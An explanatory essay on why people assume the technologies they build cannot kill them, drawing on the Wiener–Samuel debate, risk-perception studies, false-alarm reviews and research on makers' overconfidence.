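# Why people assume that the technologies they build cannot kill them, and how the assumption affects risk judgement

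## What the assumption is and where it was first stated

The assumption of control over made things ("the assumption") is the belief that what people have made stays under their control and cannot seriously harm them. People who hold it have little reason to check whether a dam, a drug, an aircraft or an artificial intelligence (AI) system might kill its makers. The belief is old, and the people who hold it rarely write it down. One of the clearest early statements is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the belief in order to reject it.

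Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written the founding book of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal Science published it in May 1960. He began with a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in. People often drew the stronger conclusion that a machine made by man "must remain continually subject to man", who could interfere with it or change its policy at any time. Many had therefore dismissed the dangers of machines and rejected the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener rejected this whole attitude. He noted that the machines of Butler's time had supplied only power, while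 those of 1960 did some thinking and communicating, so beliefs that had seemed self-evident about the older machines did not apply to the newer ones.

### How a machine can outrun its maker

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel at IBM. The simplest such program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, explains how the score can combine features of the position, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each with its own weight. Suppose the weights are 9, 4 and 4. Move A rates 2, 1 and 1 on the three features, and move B rates 1, 2 and 3. A scores 26 and B scores 29, so the program plays B. A learning program also records its games, and occasionally stops playing to work out which weights would have gone best with the games it won. If the weights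 change to 10, 3 and 2, A scores 25 and B scores 22, so the program now plays A in the same position.

Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights in his checkers programs, but he did not choose the weights that resulted. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the programs markedly outplayed the people who had programmed them. Wiener argued that Samuel, who lost, cannot have foreseen all the play, since a man who had foreseen it would have had no trouble winning. The result is limited, because the programs stayed clumsy in the end game and Samuel was no expert. By Wiener's account, Samuel could win again after a little more instruction and practice, although *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in Fortune magazine, reported that the program by then beat him consistently. The case still supports Wiener's point that a maker can fail to foresee what his own machine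 will do.

He then conceded that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine works much faster than its makers can think, so they may understand what it was doing only long after it has finished. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can sense the danger and react.

Wiener then argued that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who does not know when to stop it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output can switch it off at any time, but he may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch therefore protects people only if they can notice the trouble, understand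 it and act before the machine does irreversible harm.

If nobody can correct a machine once it is running, its goal has to be right at the start. Wiener had made this point as early as 1949, in an essay that The New York Times requested and then turned down. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his warning that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. By 1960 he was applying it to nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win exactly as specified and still lose the nation, killing its makers.

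This argument is about what can happen and doesn't estimate how often. A checkers program can surprise its author without hurting anyone, and whether surprising behaviour turns dangerous depends on what the machine can affect and how quickly. In "Machines Smarter Than Men?", a February 1964 interview in *U.S. News & World Report*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He thought people could keep machines under control as long as they used them to extend their own powers and did not leave the decisions to the machines.

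### Samuel's reply

Wiener had attributed the belief to the man in the street, but Arthur Samuel, who built the program Wiener cited, defended it in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from an infrequent malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Newspapers presented the reply as reassurance from IBM's experts, as a clipping reproduced by Freethink shows.

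Samuel made two claims here that need separate answers. In his remarks about genies, will and intentions, he denied that a machine could want anything of its own. In his remarks about instruction, and about what goes in and what comes out, he claimed that a machine is predictable because its maker's input accounts for its output. Wiener did not need to dispute the claim about will, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without having a will of its own.

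Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about predictability than their tone suggests. Wiener granted that the designer had built in the program's unexpected skill "in one sense". But a maker can put in everything that determines a result without knowing the result, as anyone does when typing a long multiplication into a calculator. Samuel did not even put in everything that shaped his checkers program, because a learning program picks up part of its style from its opponents' moves. Burck reports that Samuel attributed his defeats to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. This is very nearly Wiener's premise. Samuel concluded from it that the machine used nothing a person could not know, while Wiener concluded that the person would find out too late. Wiener has the stronger argument about safety, since knowledge that arrives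 years after an accident does not prevent it. Samuel also gave too little weight to his exception for malfunctions, because rare failures are one way that well-made machines kill people.

He did have an argument that, if correct, would mean the makers were safe. He told Fortune that people must understand a task better than a machine will before they can instruct the machine in it, so man as "the great originator" necessarily stays on top. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of man, but guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He thought the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking, which would also give them more control. The argument is weak because it assumes that people must understand something to build it. Engineers now train AI systems on data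 without writing the rules those systems end up following, and they cannot yet explain a good deal of what they have built.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he never changed his mind. Nearly twenty years later, in comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that the computer had done a great deal of good. Two decades of useful machines supported this view, but by his own account they had mainly stored and processed information, and the automatic factory that Wiener had pictured did not yet fully exist. Samuel's evidence therefore included few machines of the kind that had worried Wiener, fast ones that act on the world without human intervention.

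### Three beliefs inside the assumption

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner split the conventional view of technology into three notions: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control the things they make, and that technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on how people use it. Winner called these notions "conspicuously reasonable" but thought that all three had fallen into doubt.

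Makers know a lot about what they build. They choose the parts, put them together and can take them apart again, and they work from experience or from an established science. Aristotle, whom Winner cites, ranked the craftsman above the merely experienced man because the craftsman knows why a thing works as well as that it works. Nobody knows a volcano in this way. An engineer can also load a sample of lift cable until it snaps, then fit one several times stronger than the lift will ever need, whereas natural hazards have no such safety margin. But when parts interact, a maker can know every part and still not know what the whole will do. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls a system complex if knowing the functions and states of its components is not enough to predict its behaviour accurately. Winner's own objection, that most people understand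 only a small part of the technology around them and are helpless when it breaks, is weaker. It is true of users, and of specialists outside their field, but it does not show that specialists misunderstand their own products, a question on which psychologists have since run experiments.

People also seem to have good reason to trust their control over the devices they build, but that control works only on dangers that somebody has noticed. They fit a device with the switch, brake or valve that its purpose requires, and the manufacturer can withdraw a faulty model. They can even plan how a device fails. A pump, for example, does much less damage if it breaks down by emptying itself than if it explodes under pressure. Wiener, who supplied this example, judged such failsafe devices useful against a danger that people understand but of very little value against one that they have not recognised.

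Withdrawing a product also doesn't remove the knowledge of how to make it. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that computers were by then "an irreversible piece of knowledge". In the same article, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT and was far less worried, compared halting the technology to keeping a river from the sea. He thought the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow. Winner's doubts about control concern large systems more than single devices. Weapons systems, motorways and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum and have consequences that nobody intended. Managing them takes more technology, which may itself prove fragile.

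The idea that technology is neutral rests on the fact that the same object can be used for good or bad ends. Fano's example was the knife, which nobody would ban even though it is a weapon as well as a tool for eating. Of Winner's three notions, neutrality reassures makers the least, because a neutral tool can still kill, even if the blame falls on its user. The idea also fits a knife, which does nothing when nobody is holding it, better than a learning machine, which keeps choosing moves after its user stops controlling it. Winner raised a different difficulty, that some technologies favour certain ends and displace others whatever their users intend, as industry displaced the highest ideals of medieval society.

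Understanding a technology is different from being able to control it. A chemist may know precisely how an explosive works and still lose control of it in a warehouse fire. Doctors gave aspirin in well-controlled doses for decades before anyone knew how it worked. So evidence that makers do not fully understand a technology does not settle whether they can control it, and good control today does not prove that they understand it.

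### Hazard, risk, calibration and complacency

A father builds a tree house for his children, three metres off the ground. The drop is a hazard, which OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines as "a potential source of harm". The risk combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. A railing would lower the risk without changing the hazard, since the drop would still be three metres.

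Specialists do not agree on a single definition of risk. Aven and colleagues list seven acceptable definitions and several ways to measure it. One way is to multiply the chance that a hazardous event occurs, the chance that somebody is exposed to it, and the damage expected if somebody is. Suppose a floorboard has a 1 in 50 chance of giving way in a given summer, a child is standing on it in half of such cases, and one fall in five breaks a bone. The risk is then measured as 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one broken bone in 500 summers. Aven and colleagues caution that no such figure is the risk itself, and that expected values are useful for decisions about large populations and individual risk but not much else. The average can be low even if a single accident would kill everybody. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as without unacceptable risk, so a father who calls the tree house safe is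 judging both how large the risk is and how much risk he will accept.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If the father is 99 percent sure of each of his hundred joints, and well calibrated, about one joint will fail. If ten fail, he was overconfident. We can't tell from a single joint that survives the winter, because we would expect that if the chance of survival were 99 percent, and it would be no great surprise if the chance were 60 percent.

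Complacency means taking less care than the real risk warrants, in checks or precautions, because the thing feels safe. For four years the father tightens the bolts every spring. In the fifth year he doesn't, because nothing has ever come loose. That is complacency if the wood around the bolts has rotted, but not if the structure is as sound as he thinks.

### Belief, truth and conduct

Suppose a father builds his children a tree house and doesn't check that its bolts are tight. We can ask whether he believes that nothing he has built could hurt them, whether he is wrong about this tree house, and whether the belief is why he didn't check the bolts. People arguing about dangerous technology tend to treat these as one question, though each needs its own kind of evidence.

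Finding out whether people hold the assumption requires asking them, or observing them in conditions that rule out other explanations. Their behaviour alone is weak evidence, because people also skip precautions when they are short of time or money, or when a rival is about to finish first. Wiener offered only his impression of the public. Samuel's reply is better evidence, but it records the opinion of one builder.

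Whether the belief is false is an engineering question that has to be answered case by case. Most kettles and bridges never harm the people who made them, and Samuel was right that his checkers program posed no danger to him. But "I built it, so it is safe" is bad reasoning even when the thing is safe, and it will mislead the builder the first time he makes something that behaves unlike his earlier work.

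The assumption's effect on conduct is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing people who face the same hazard under the same pressures but believe different things about it. Without that comparison, it is easy to blame the assumption for decisions it did not cause. For example, builders who announce a serious risk of catastrophe and carry on building do not hold the assumption, so they must have another reason for continuing.

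## Who underrates technological danger: the public or the builders

Wiener attributed the assumption to the man in the street based on his own impression. Psychologists have since questioned ordinary people, and most of the answers contradict him. People tend to fear a chemical more than a poisonous plant, and a power station more than a volcano. If they believed that man-made things could not hurt them, we would expect the reverse.

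### The same injury from nature and from technology

In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, most of them American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. The misfortunes in each pair differed only in their cause. For example, a rash came from poison ivy or formaldehyde, a town had to evacuate because of a volcano or a power plant accident, and thirty elderly people died from a heat wave or carbon monoxide. Participants marked on a five-point scale which version seemed more dangerous, scarier, likelier and more unfair, and which they would prefer if one had to happen.

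In nine of the ten pairs, significantly more people picked the artificial version as the more dangerous. For the rash, 144 people chose formaldehyde and 8 chose poison ivy. For food poisoning, 79 thought a fast-food meal more dangerous and 12 an organic restaurant, but 94 saw no difference. The exception was the pair in the title, for which 72 people thought the power line more dangerous and 57 the lightning, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked which they would rather suffer, participants leaned towards the natural version in all ten pairs. Of the 185 participants, 97 individually showed a statistically significant preference for natural harms, and none showed one for artificial harms.

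Their judgements of likelihood followed no such pattern. They thought the artificial version more likely in five pairs and the natural version more likely in four, with one tie. People seem to have drawn on ordinary knowledge: 137 thought a burn from a downed power line more likely than one from lightning, while 20 thought the opposite, and 166 thought poison ivy the more likely cause of a rash, while only 7 chose formaldehyde. Likelihood matters more than dread here because the assumption is about whether technologies will do harm, and every pair in the study began with harm that had already happened. Someone can dread nerve gas and still feel sure they will never encounter it. So the study counts against the idea that people dismiss technological harm, but it doesn't show that they expect technology to cause harm more often than nature does.

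The harms in each pair also differ in ways other than origin. One pair compares a dog bite with a stabbing, and another compares a hiking accident with a car crash. Rudski and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who called the car crash more dangerous may have been thinking of how car crashes usually end. A second group of 91 people held a perpetrator more responsible for the artificial version in nine of the ten pairs and felt more outrage at it in seven. The preference for natural harms remained after the researchers accounted for responsibility and outrage, but this was a weak test because there were only ten scenarios.

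*Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments. Participants judged an identical loss, such as a given number of dead birds, to be worse when people had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks of each. Both technologies are man-made, so human origin cannot explain this difference. Siegrist and Sütterlin attributed it to the feelings participants already had about each technology.

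Ten years later, Siegrist and Berthold (*The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, 2024) asked 531 people in Germany to rate eight hazards from 1 (no risk) to 6 (very high risk). Pesticides, preservatives, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food averaged 3.8. Lightning, swimming accidents, falls in the mountains and complications of childbirth averaged 3.1. People who saw nature as benevolent and superior to anything human tended to give higher ratings, especially for the man-made hazards. The study was a survey, not a repeat of the earlier experiments, and it has two weaknesses. The natural hazards are sudden accidents or medical emergencies, while the man-made ones are things people eat or absorb over years. Participants also rated the hazards just after answering 14 questions about the beauty and harmony of nature.

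### The affect heuristic

The feelings that Siegrist and Sütterlin measured play a part in a mental shortcut called the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky a thing is partly by how much they like it. If they like a technology, they rate its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they do the opposite. They have little reason to do this, because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

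Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in 2000 by telling people about either a technology's risks or its benefits, but not both. People who learned that a technology was riskier then judged it less beneficial. People who learned of greater benefits judged the risks to be lower, which is the effect that bears on the assumption. The correlation between the two judgements was −0.74, but the margin of error ran from −0.92 to −0.30, so the true link could have been modest. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies.

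Efendic and colleagues illustrate the explanation with nuclear energy. A person who reads about how uranium harms human health feels worse about nuclear energy as a whole, and then rates its benefits lower too. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because people could also infer low risk from high benefits by reasoning alone. For example, they might suppose that engineers who made something so useful probably made it safe as well.

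In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to be less prone to judging beneficial technologies as less harmful, but found them more prone to it. They asked 3,228 Swedes about vaccines, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology, then compared the 635 who most enjoyed effortful thinking with the 500 who enjoyed it least. For gene technology in plant breeding, the correlation between judged benefit and judged harm to humans was −0.51 in the first group and +0.36 in the second. The positive correlation may be partly an artefact. The second group's average ratings were close to 7 out of 11 for nearly every benefit and harm, as happens when people tick similar numbers down a page, and that habit alone would produce a positive correlation. The negative correlation is harder to dismiss, and it is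 the relevant one for builders, most of whom presumably enjoy thinking.

Builders usually have good reasons to like what they build, since it pays their salaries and they may be proud of it. The affect heuristic therefore predicts that they will underrate its risks. It predicts the same of the public when a technology clearly benefits them, and attitudes to medical X-rays are consistent with this. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that people in the United States and elsewhere consistently see high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste but much lower risk in X-rays, although all three expose people to radiation. Slovic attributes this difference partly to trust in whoever manages the technology and partly to direct personal benefit. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does, and X-rays as more risky.

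### Thirty hazards, four groups

*Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), is the best-known comparison of experts with lay people. Four groups judged the risk of thirty activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service club, and a small group of professional risk assessors. Each participant ranked the thirty from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

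The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than these lay groups did, and they also gave lower ratings to police work and mountain climbing. But they rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier, so they were more worried than the public about several familiar and useful technologies.

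Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the scores with estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to use "risk" to mean much the same thing as yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. A combination of four factors predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly: how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, how many deaths they expected in a normal year, and how many they expected in a disastrous one.

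Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year went disastrously, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, a figure that leaves out later cancers. The respondents may well have been too pessimistic, but a person can also weigh disasters heavily without getting any fact wrong. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. The expected toll of the second is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year, the same as the first. An expert who goes by average annual deaths will rate the two equally, but a lay person may rate the second higher because it could kill 100,000 people in a single year, which the average doesn't show.

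Lay people and experts also rated the hazards on nine qualities, and both groups placed nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable one, including "uncontrollable". People who call a technology uncontrollable are not assuming that it cannot kill them.

The experts in this study assessed risks for a living, and they didn't build reactors or manufacture pesticides. Researchers in Sweden got closer to the builders by comparing nuclear experts with the public, and found that the experts rated nuclear risks far lower. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the experts did so because they assumed the technology couldn't kill them or because they knew more and the public was wrong.

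### AI experts and the American public

A more recent comparison, on AI, shows a wide gap between the public and experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The surveys asked both groups what AI would do over the next 20 years, and Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* gives their answers on major harm.

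| View of AI | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More likely to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| More likely to harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 18% | 46% |

The question about major harm comes closest to measuring the assumption, though it doesn't mention death, and respondents could have been thinking of unemployment or fraud. The share of experts who thought such harm unlikely was two and a half times the public's, but it was still less than half. One in five experts expected major harm, so experts don't share a belief that their products are harmless. They also worried about some specific failures as much as the public did. For example, 70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were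 highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much.

McClain and colleagues defined experts as people who had written papers for, or presented at, any of 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences covered policy and ethics, and many of the experts do not build AI. The results represent only those who replied, since there is no census of AI experts to weight the answers against. The experts at private companies are the closest group in the survey to builders, and 63 percent of them expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55 percent of the university experts. The two groups differed more over trust, with 60 percent of the university experts and 39 percent of the company experts having little or no confidence in American companies to develop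 and use AI responsibly. Optimism varied more by sex than by employer, as 63 percent of the male experts and 36 percent of the female experts expected a positive effect on the country.

Pew surveyed the public again in 2026 but not the experts, so the comparison between them still relies on answers from 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 percent of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. By June, according to Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent felt more excited than concerned, compared with 37 and 18 percent in 2021.

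Over the same years, Americans took up chatbots in large numbers, and about half of adults now use them. Use alone evidently doesn't reassure people. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, are more likely than older adults to expect it to harm society and themselves, although on a simple reading of the affect heuristic, a useful and familiar product should have come to seem safer. Young people may find a chatbot handy for an essay and still expect it to take the job they were studying for. In June, 71 percent of all adults told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs.

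### Whose fears proved right

These surveys show who is more afraid, but finding out who is mistaken requires comparing past fears with what happened. In a 1977 book, Edward Lawless did this for 45 public alarms about technology. He judged that in more than a quarter of the cases the danger was smaller than the technology's opponents had claimed, and that in more than half it was probably greater than the proponents had admitted.

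Lawless was judging many of these cases while the science was still young. A generation later, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University went back to 31 of them, all from 1948 to 1971. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports his finding that 18 of the warnings were about real threats to health and 13 were not. The alarm in that period over the drug thalidomide was true, while the one over weedkiller on cranberries was false. A citizen who believed all 31 warnings would therefore have been right only somewhat more often than a manufacturer who dismissed them all.

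Mazur also found that alarms that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those raised by a government agent or a citizens' group. The amount of press coverage an alarm received was unrelated to whether it was true. Scientists who studied a product but had not made it therefore had the best record, which complicates a comparison between only the public and the builders.

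The European Environment Agency published a much more lopsided count in 2013. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 claims that regulators had overreacted to a harmless activity, and confirmed only four. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases where critics had looked at one danger and missed another.

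Hansen and Tickner found so few false alarms partly because their test was strict. A case counted only if a government had acted on the fear and scientists had later become at least 67 percent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. The scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't count, because no government restricted the vaccine. That scare began with a 1998 report on 12 children, and vaccination rates in Britain fell, but large studies found no link. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but it leaves out one of the clearest examples on record of the public overrating a man-made danger. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the share of false alarms could also rise from under 5 percent to more than a third.

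On the other hand, only two of the four confirmed false alarms were about technology, one over the sweetener saccharin and one over irradiated food. The other two were about disease. In 1976 the American government prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it planned for a crop disease that did far less damage than it feared.

A more serious problem is that neither Lawless, Mazur nor the European review chose cases at random. Lawless chose alarms that had become public controversies. Hansen and Tickner took most of theirs from four works that collected alleged false alarms, so their list should contain more false alarms than a fair sample would, which makes it more striking that they confirmed so few. But none of these lists includes the technologies that nobody worried about. Some of those were harmless, and the public was right to ignore them, but others hurt people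 without any warning, so both the public and the builders had misjudged them. Without those cases, we can say that many alarms were justified, but not how often either side misjudges a new technology.

### Where the assumption fits

The assumption that technology cannot kill us does not describe how the general public sees nuclear power, pesticides and AI, which many people fear more than specialists do. It better describes how the public sees X-rays, surgery and household electricity, which have obvious benefits and worry experts more than laypeople. Even for these, rating the risk as low is far from believing that no harm is possible.

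The assumption fits specialists best when they are judging the technology they work on, as the Swedish nuclear experts and the AI experts in companies were. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the gaps suggests, because most studies recruited experts of some kind and few recruited builders. A specialist's low risk rating may also be correct, or may reflect who enters the field, since people who think a technology is dangerous can choose another career. The assumption also doesn't fit the many AI researchers who put a substantial probability on catastrophe.

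## How makers overestimate their understanding of what they made

Specialists who rate their own technology as safe may be right, because they know more about it than the public does, but they may also know less than they think. The idea that makers understand what they make is much older than the engineering profession. Its best-known defender is Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples.

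### Vico's principle

In a 1710 book, Vico claimed that the Latin words *verum* (true) and *factum* (made) were interchangeable. His etymologies were mostly bad, but this one led him to a lasting principle, that people can know the truth about what they made. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)*, he was answering a sceptic who admits to having ideas but denies knowing what causes them. Vico replied that we know the cause of whatever we make, because we are the cause. He concluded that people can understand the laws and customs they made, while only God, who made nature, can fully know it.

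Samuel's reply to Wiener follows much the same reasoning, treating the programmer as the cause of everything the machine does. But Vico credited God with complete knowledge because God contains and arranges "all the elements of things, both external and internal", as Daboin quotes him in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, and human makers rarely meet that condition. A bridge builder chooses the steel and decides where it goes, but she did not make iron behave as it does in a hard frost, so she has to learn that by testing, as a physicist would. Vico thought highly of experiments, and his account gives engineers little reason to skip such tests.

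The principle seems to suit mathematics better, since the inventor of a mathematical game supplies every element of it, but even that inventor can misjudge what the rules allow. In 1970 the mathematician John Conway published the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Conway guessed that no finite starting pattern could grow for ever, and offered 50 dollars to anyone who could prove or disprove it. Before the year was out, a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper disproved it by finding a pattern that endlessly sends out smaller patterns.

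### The illusion of explanatory depth

Conway knew he was guessing, but psychologists have found that people often don't notice where their understanding of a device stops. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University gave the standard demonstration of this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the thing works, with each step causing the next. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell, typically by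 about one point. They had not forgotten anything between ratings, so the first rating was probably too high.

To test whether any hard writing task makes people modest, Rozenblit and Keil tried other kinds of knowledge. People overrated themselves less on national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta than on how devices work. Someone who tries to name the capital of Mongolia finds out at once whether they can, but picturing a zip's slider closing the teeth feels like an explanation until they have to say how the slider does it.

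*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also overestimate their understanding because they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it function. English makes this confusion easy because "how it works" can mean either. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and would be surprised to get an explanation of short-range radio waves.

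Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. They suspected that power would make it worse, because powerful people tend to think more abstractly. Power did make people more overconfident in general, but it had only a small effect on this illusion. This is weak evidence against the idea that builders overrate their understanding because they are in charge.

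The participants used zips but had never designed one, so their results may not apply to builders. A zip designer would presumably do very well. However, some studies have found the illusion in experts too. In one, Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject. This is probably because they remembered having understood the material and did not notice how much they had forgotten. The same could happen to an engineer whose design is fifteen years old.

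Large projects can also give makers this illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from an outside source, such as a search engine. Colleagues are also such a source, so an engineer who designs one valve in a chemical plant may feel that she understands the whole plant because she could ask somebody about any other part. But if the danger comes from how two parts interact, there may be no colleague who understands it.

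### Seven engineers and an embankment

Specialists are rarely tested on a real structure. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported one of the best-known tests in 1976. Engineers from MIT planned to pile earth on an unfinished motorway embankment, which stood on soft clay near Boston, until the ground gave way. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and foundations, to predict the height at which this would happen. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height.

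The ground failed after about 18.7 feet (5.7 metres) of extra fill. None of the engineers' seven ranges contained the true height, though we would expect three or four to contain it if the engineers had been well calibrated.

If each range had an even chance of being right and the engineers' errors were unrelated, the chance of seven misses would be 0.5 to the seventh power, or 1 in 128. But their errors were surely related. All seven were judging the same clay and had learned similar theories, so one misleading measurement could have caused several of them to miss. In the extreme case, where the seven were either all right or all wrong, the chance of seven misses would be 1 in 2. The true figure lies somewhere between the two. The result suggests that leading engineers can be overconfident, but one embankment is not enough to show how often they are.

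The width of the ranges matters more for safety than the accuracy of the predictions. If a prediction is several feet off, an engineer who gave a wide range will have left enough margin to keep people safe, but one who gave a narrow range will have led the builder to think a small margin was enough. Narrow ranges can do similar damage when engineers use them in formal estimates of accident risk.

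The embankment also illustrates Vico's condition, since people designed the bank but not the clay that failed. *Variability in Geostructural Performance Predictions* (Tang, Phoon and colleagues, 2025) attributes the errors in such forecasts to limited knowledge of the ground and imperfect models. Engineers would probably make better predictions about a steel beam from a factory that has already tested thousands like it. The test therefore tells us most about structures that depend on something their makers neither made nor fully measured.

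### Valuing one's own work

The seven engineers had not built the embankment, so they had no particular reason to be fond of it, but makers usually have a reason to be fond of what they make. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) tested whether people value a thing more because they assembled it themselves.

In the first experiment in "The IKEA Effect: When Labor Leads to Love", 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one already assembled. They then bid for the box with their own money, under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. Those who had built the box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 2.5. The box came in only one design, so the builders can't have liked it more because they had customized it to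 their taste.

The second experiment used origami. Beginners who had folded a paper frog or crane bid an average of 23 cents for it, while other people bid 5 cents for the same piece. People bid 27 cents for work by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as strangers valued an expert's. Norton and colleagues then asked another 14 students what they would bid for their own cranes and what the average student would bid. They answered 19 and 21 cents, respectively. These students seem to have mistaken their own fondness for a quality of the crane, and a maker who does this has no reason to correct for that fondness.

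The extra value depended on finishing the job. People who had built a small Lego model bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. People who had built a model and then taken it apart bid 43 and 29 cents, a gap that could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people who completed an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, and people told to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. If large projects work the same way, builders will be fondest of a product just after finishing it, when somebody has to decide whether it is safe to release.

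None of these experiments measured whether people thought the things they built were safe. Someone can love a bookcase they built and still think it unsafe for a child to climb, although the affect heuristic gives some reason to expect that people will judge things they like to be safer. The participants were mostly students, bidding small sums for things they had assembled from someone else's instructions. Norton and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker when many people share the work, as they do on an aircraft or an AI system.

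Few researchers have asked real makers how safe their own product is and then checked the answer. The studies of explanation mostly tested users, Hynes and Vanmarcke tested specialists on a structure that was not their own, and Norton and colleagues tested makers on price. A fairly simple study could be done before a company tests a product to destruction. The product's designers, and equally qualified engineers from another firm who had read the same documents, would each give a range for the load at which it will fail. If the designers' ranges missed more often, and on the unsafe side, we would know that making a thing distorts a person's judgement of it. Until somebody runs enough of these tests, that remains a reasonable guess.

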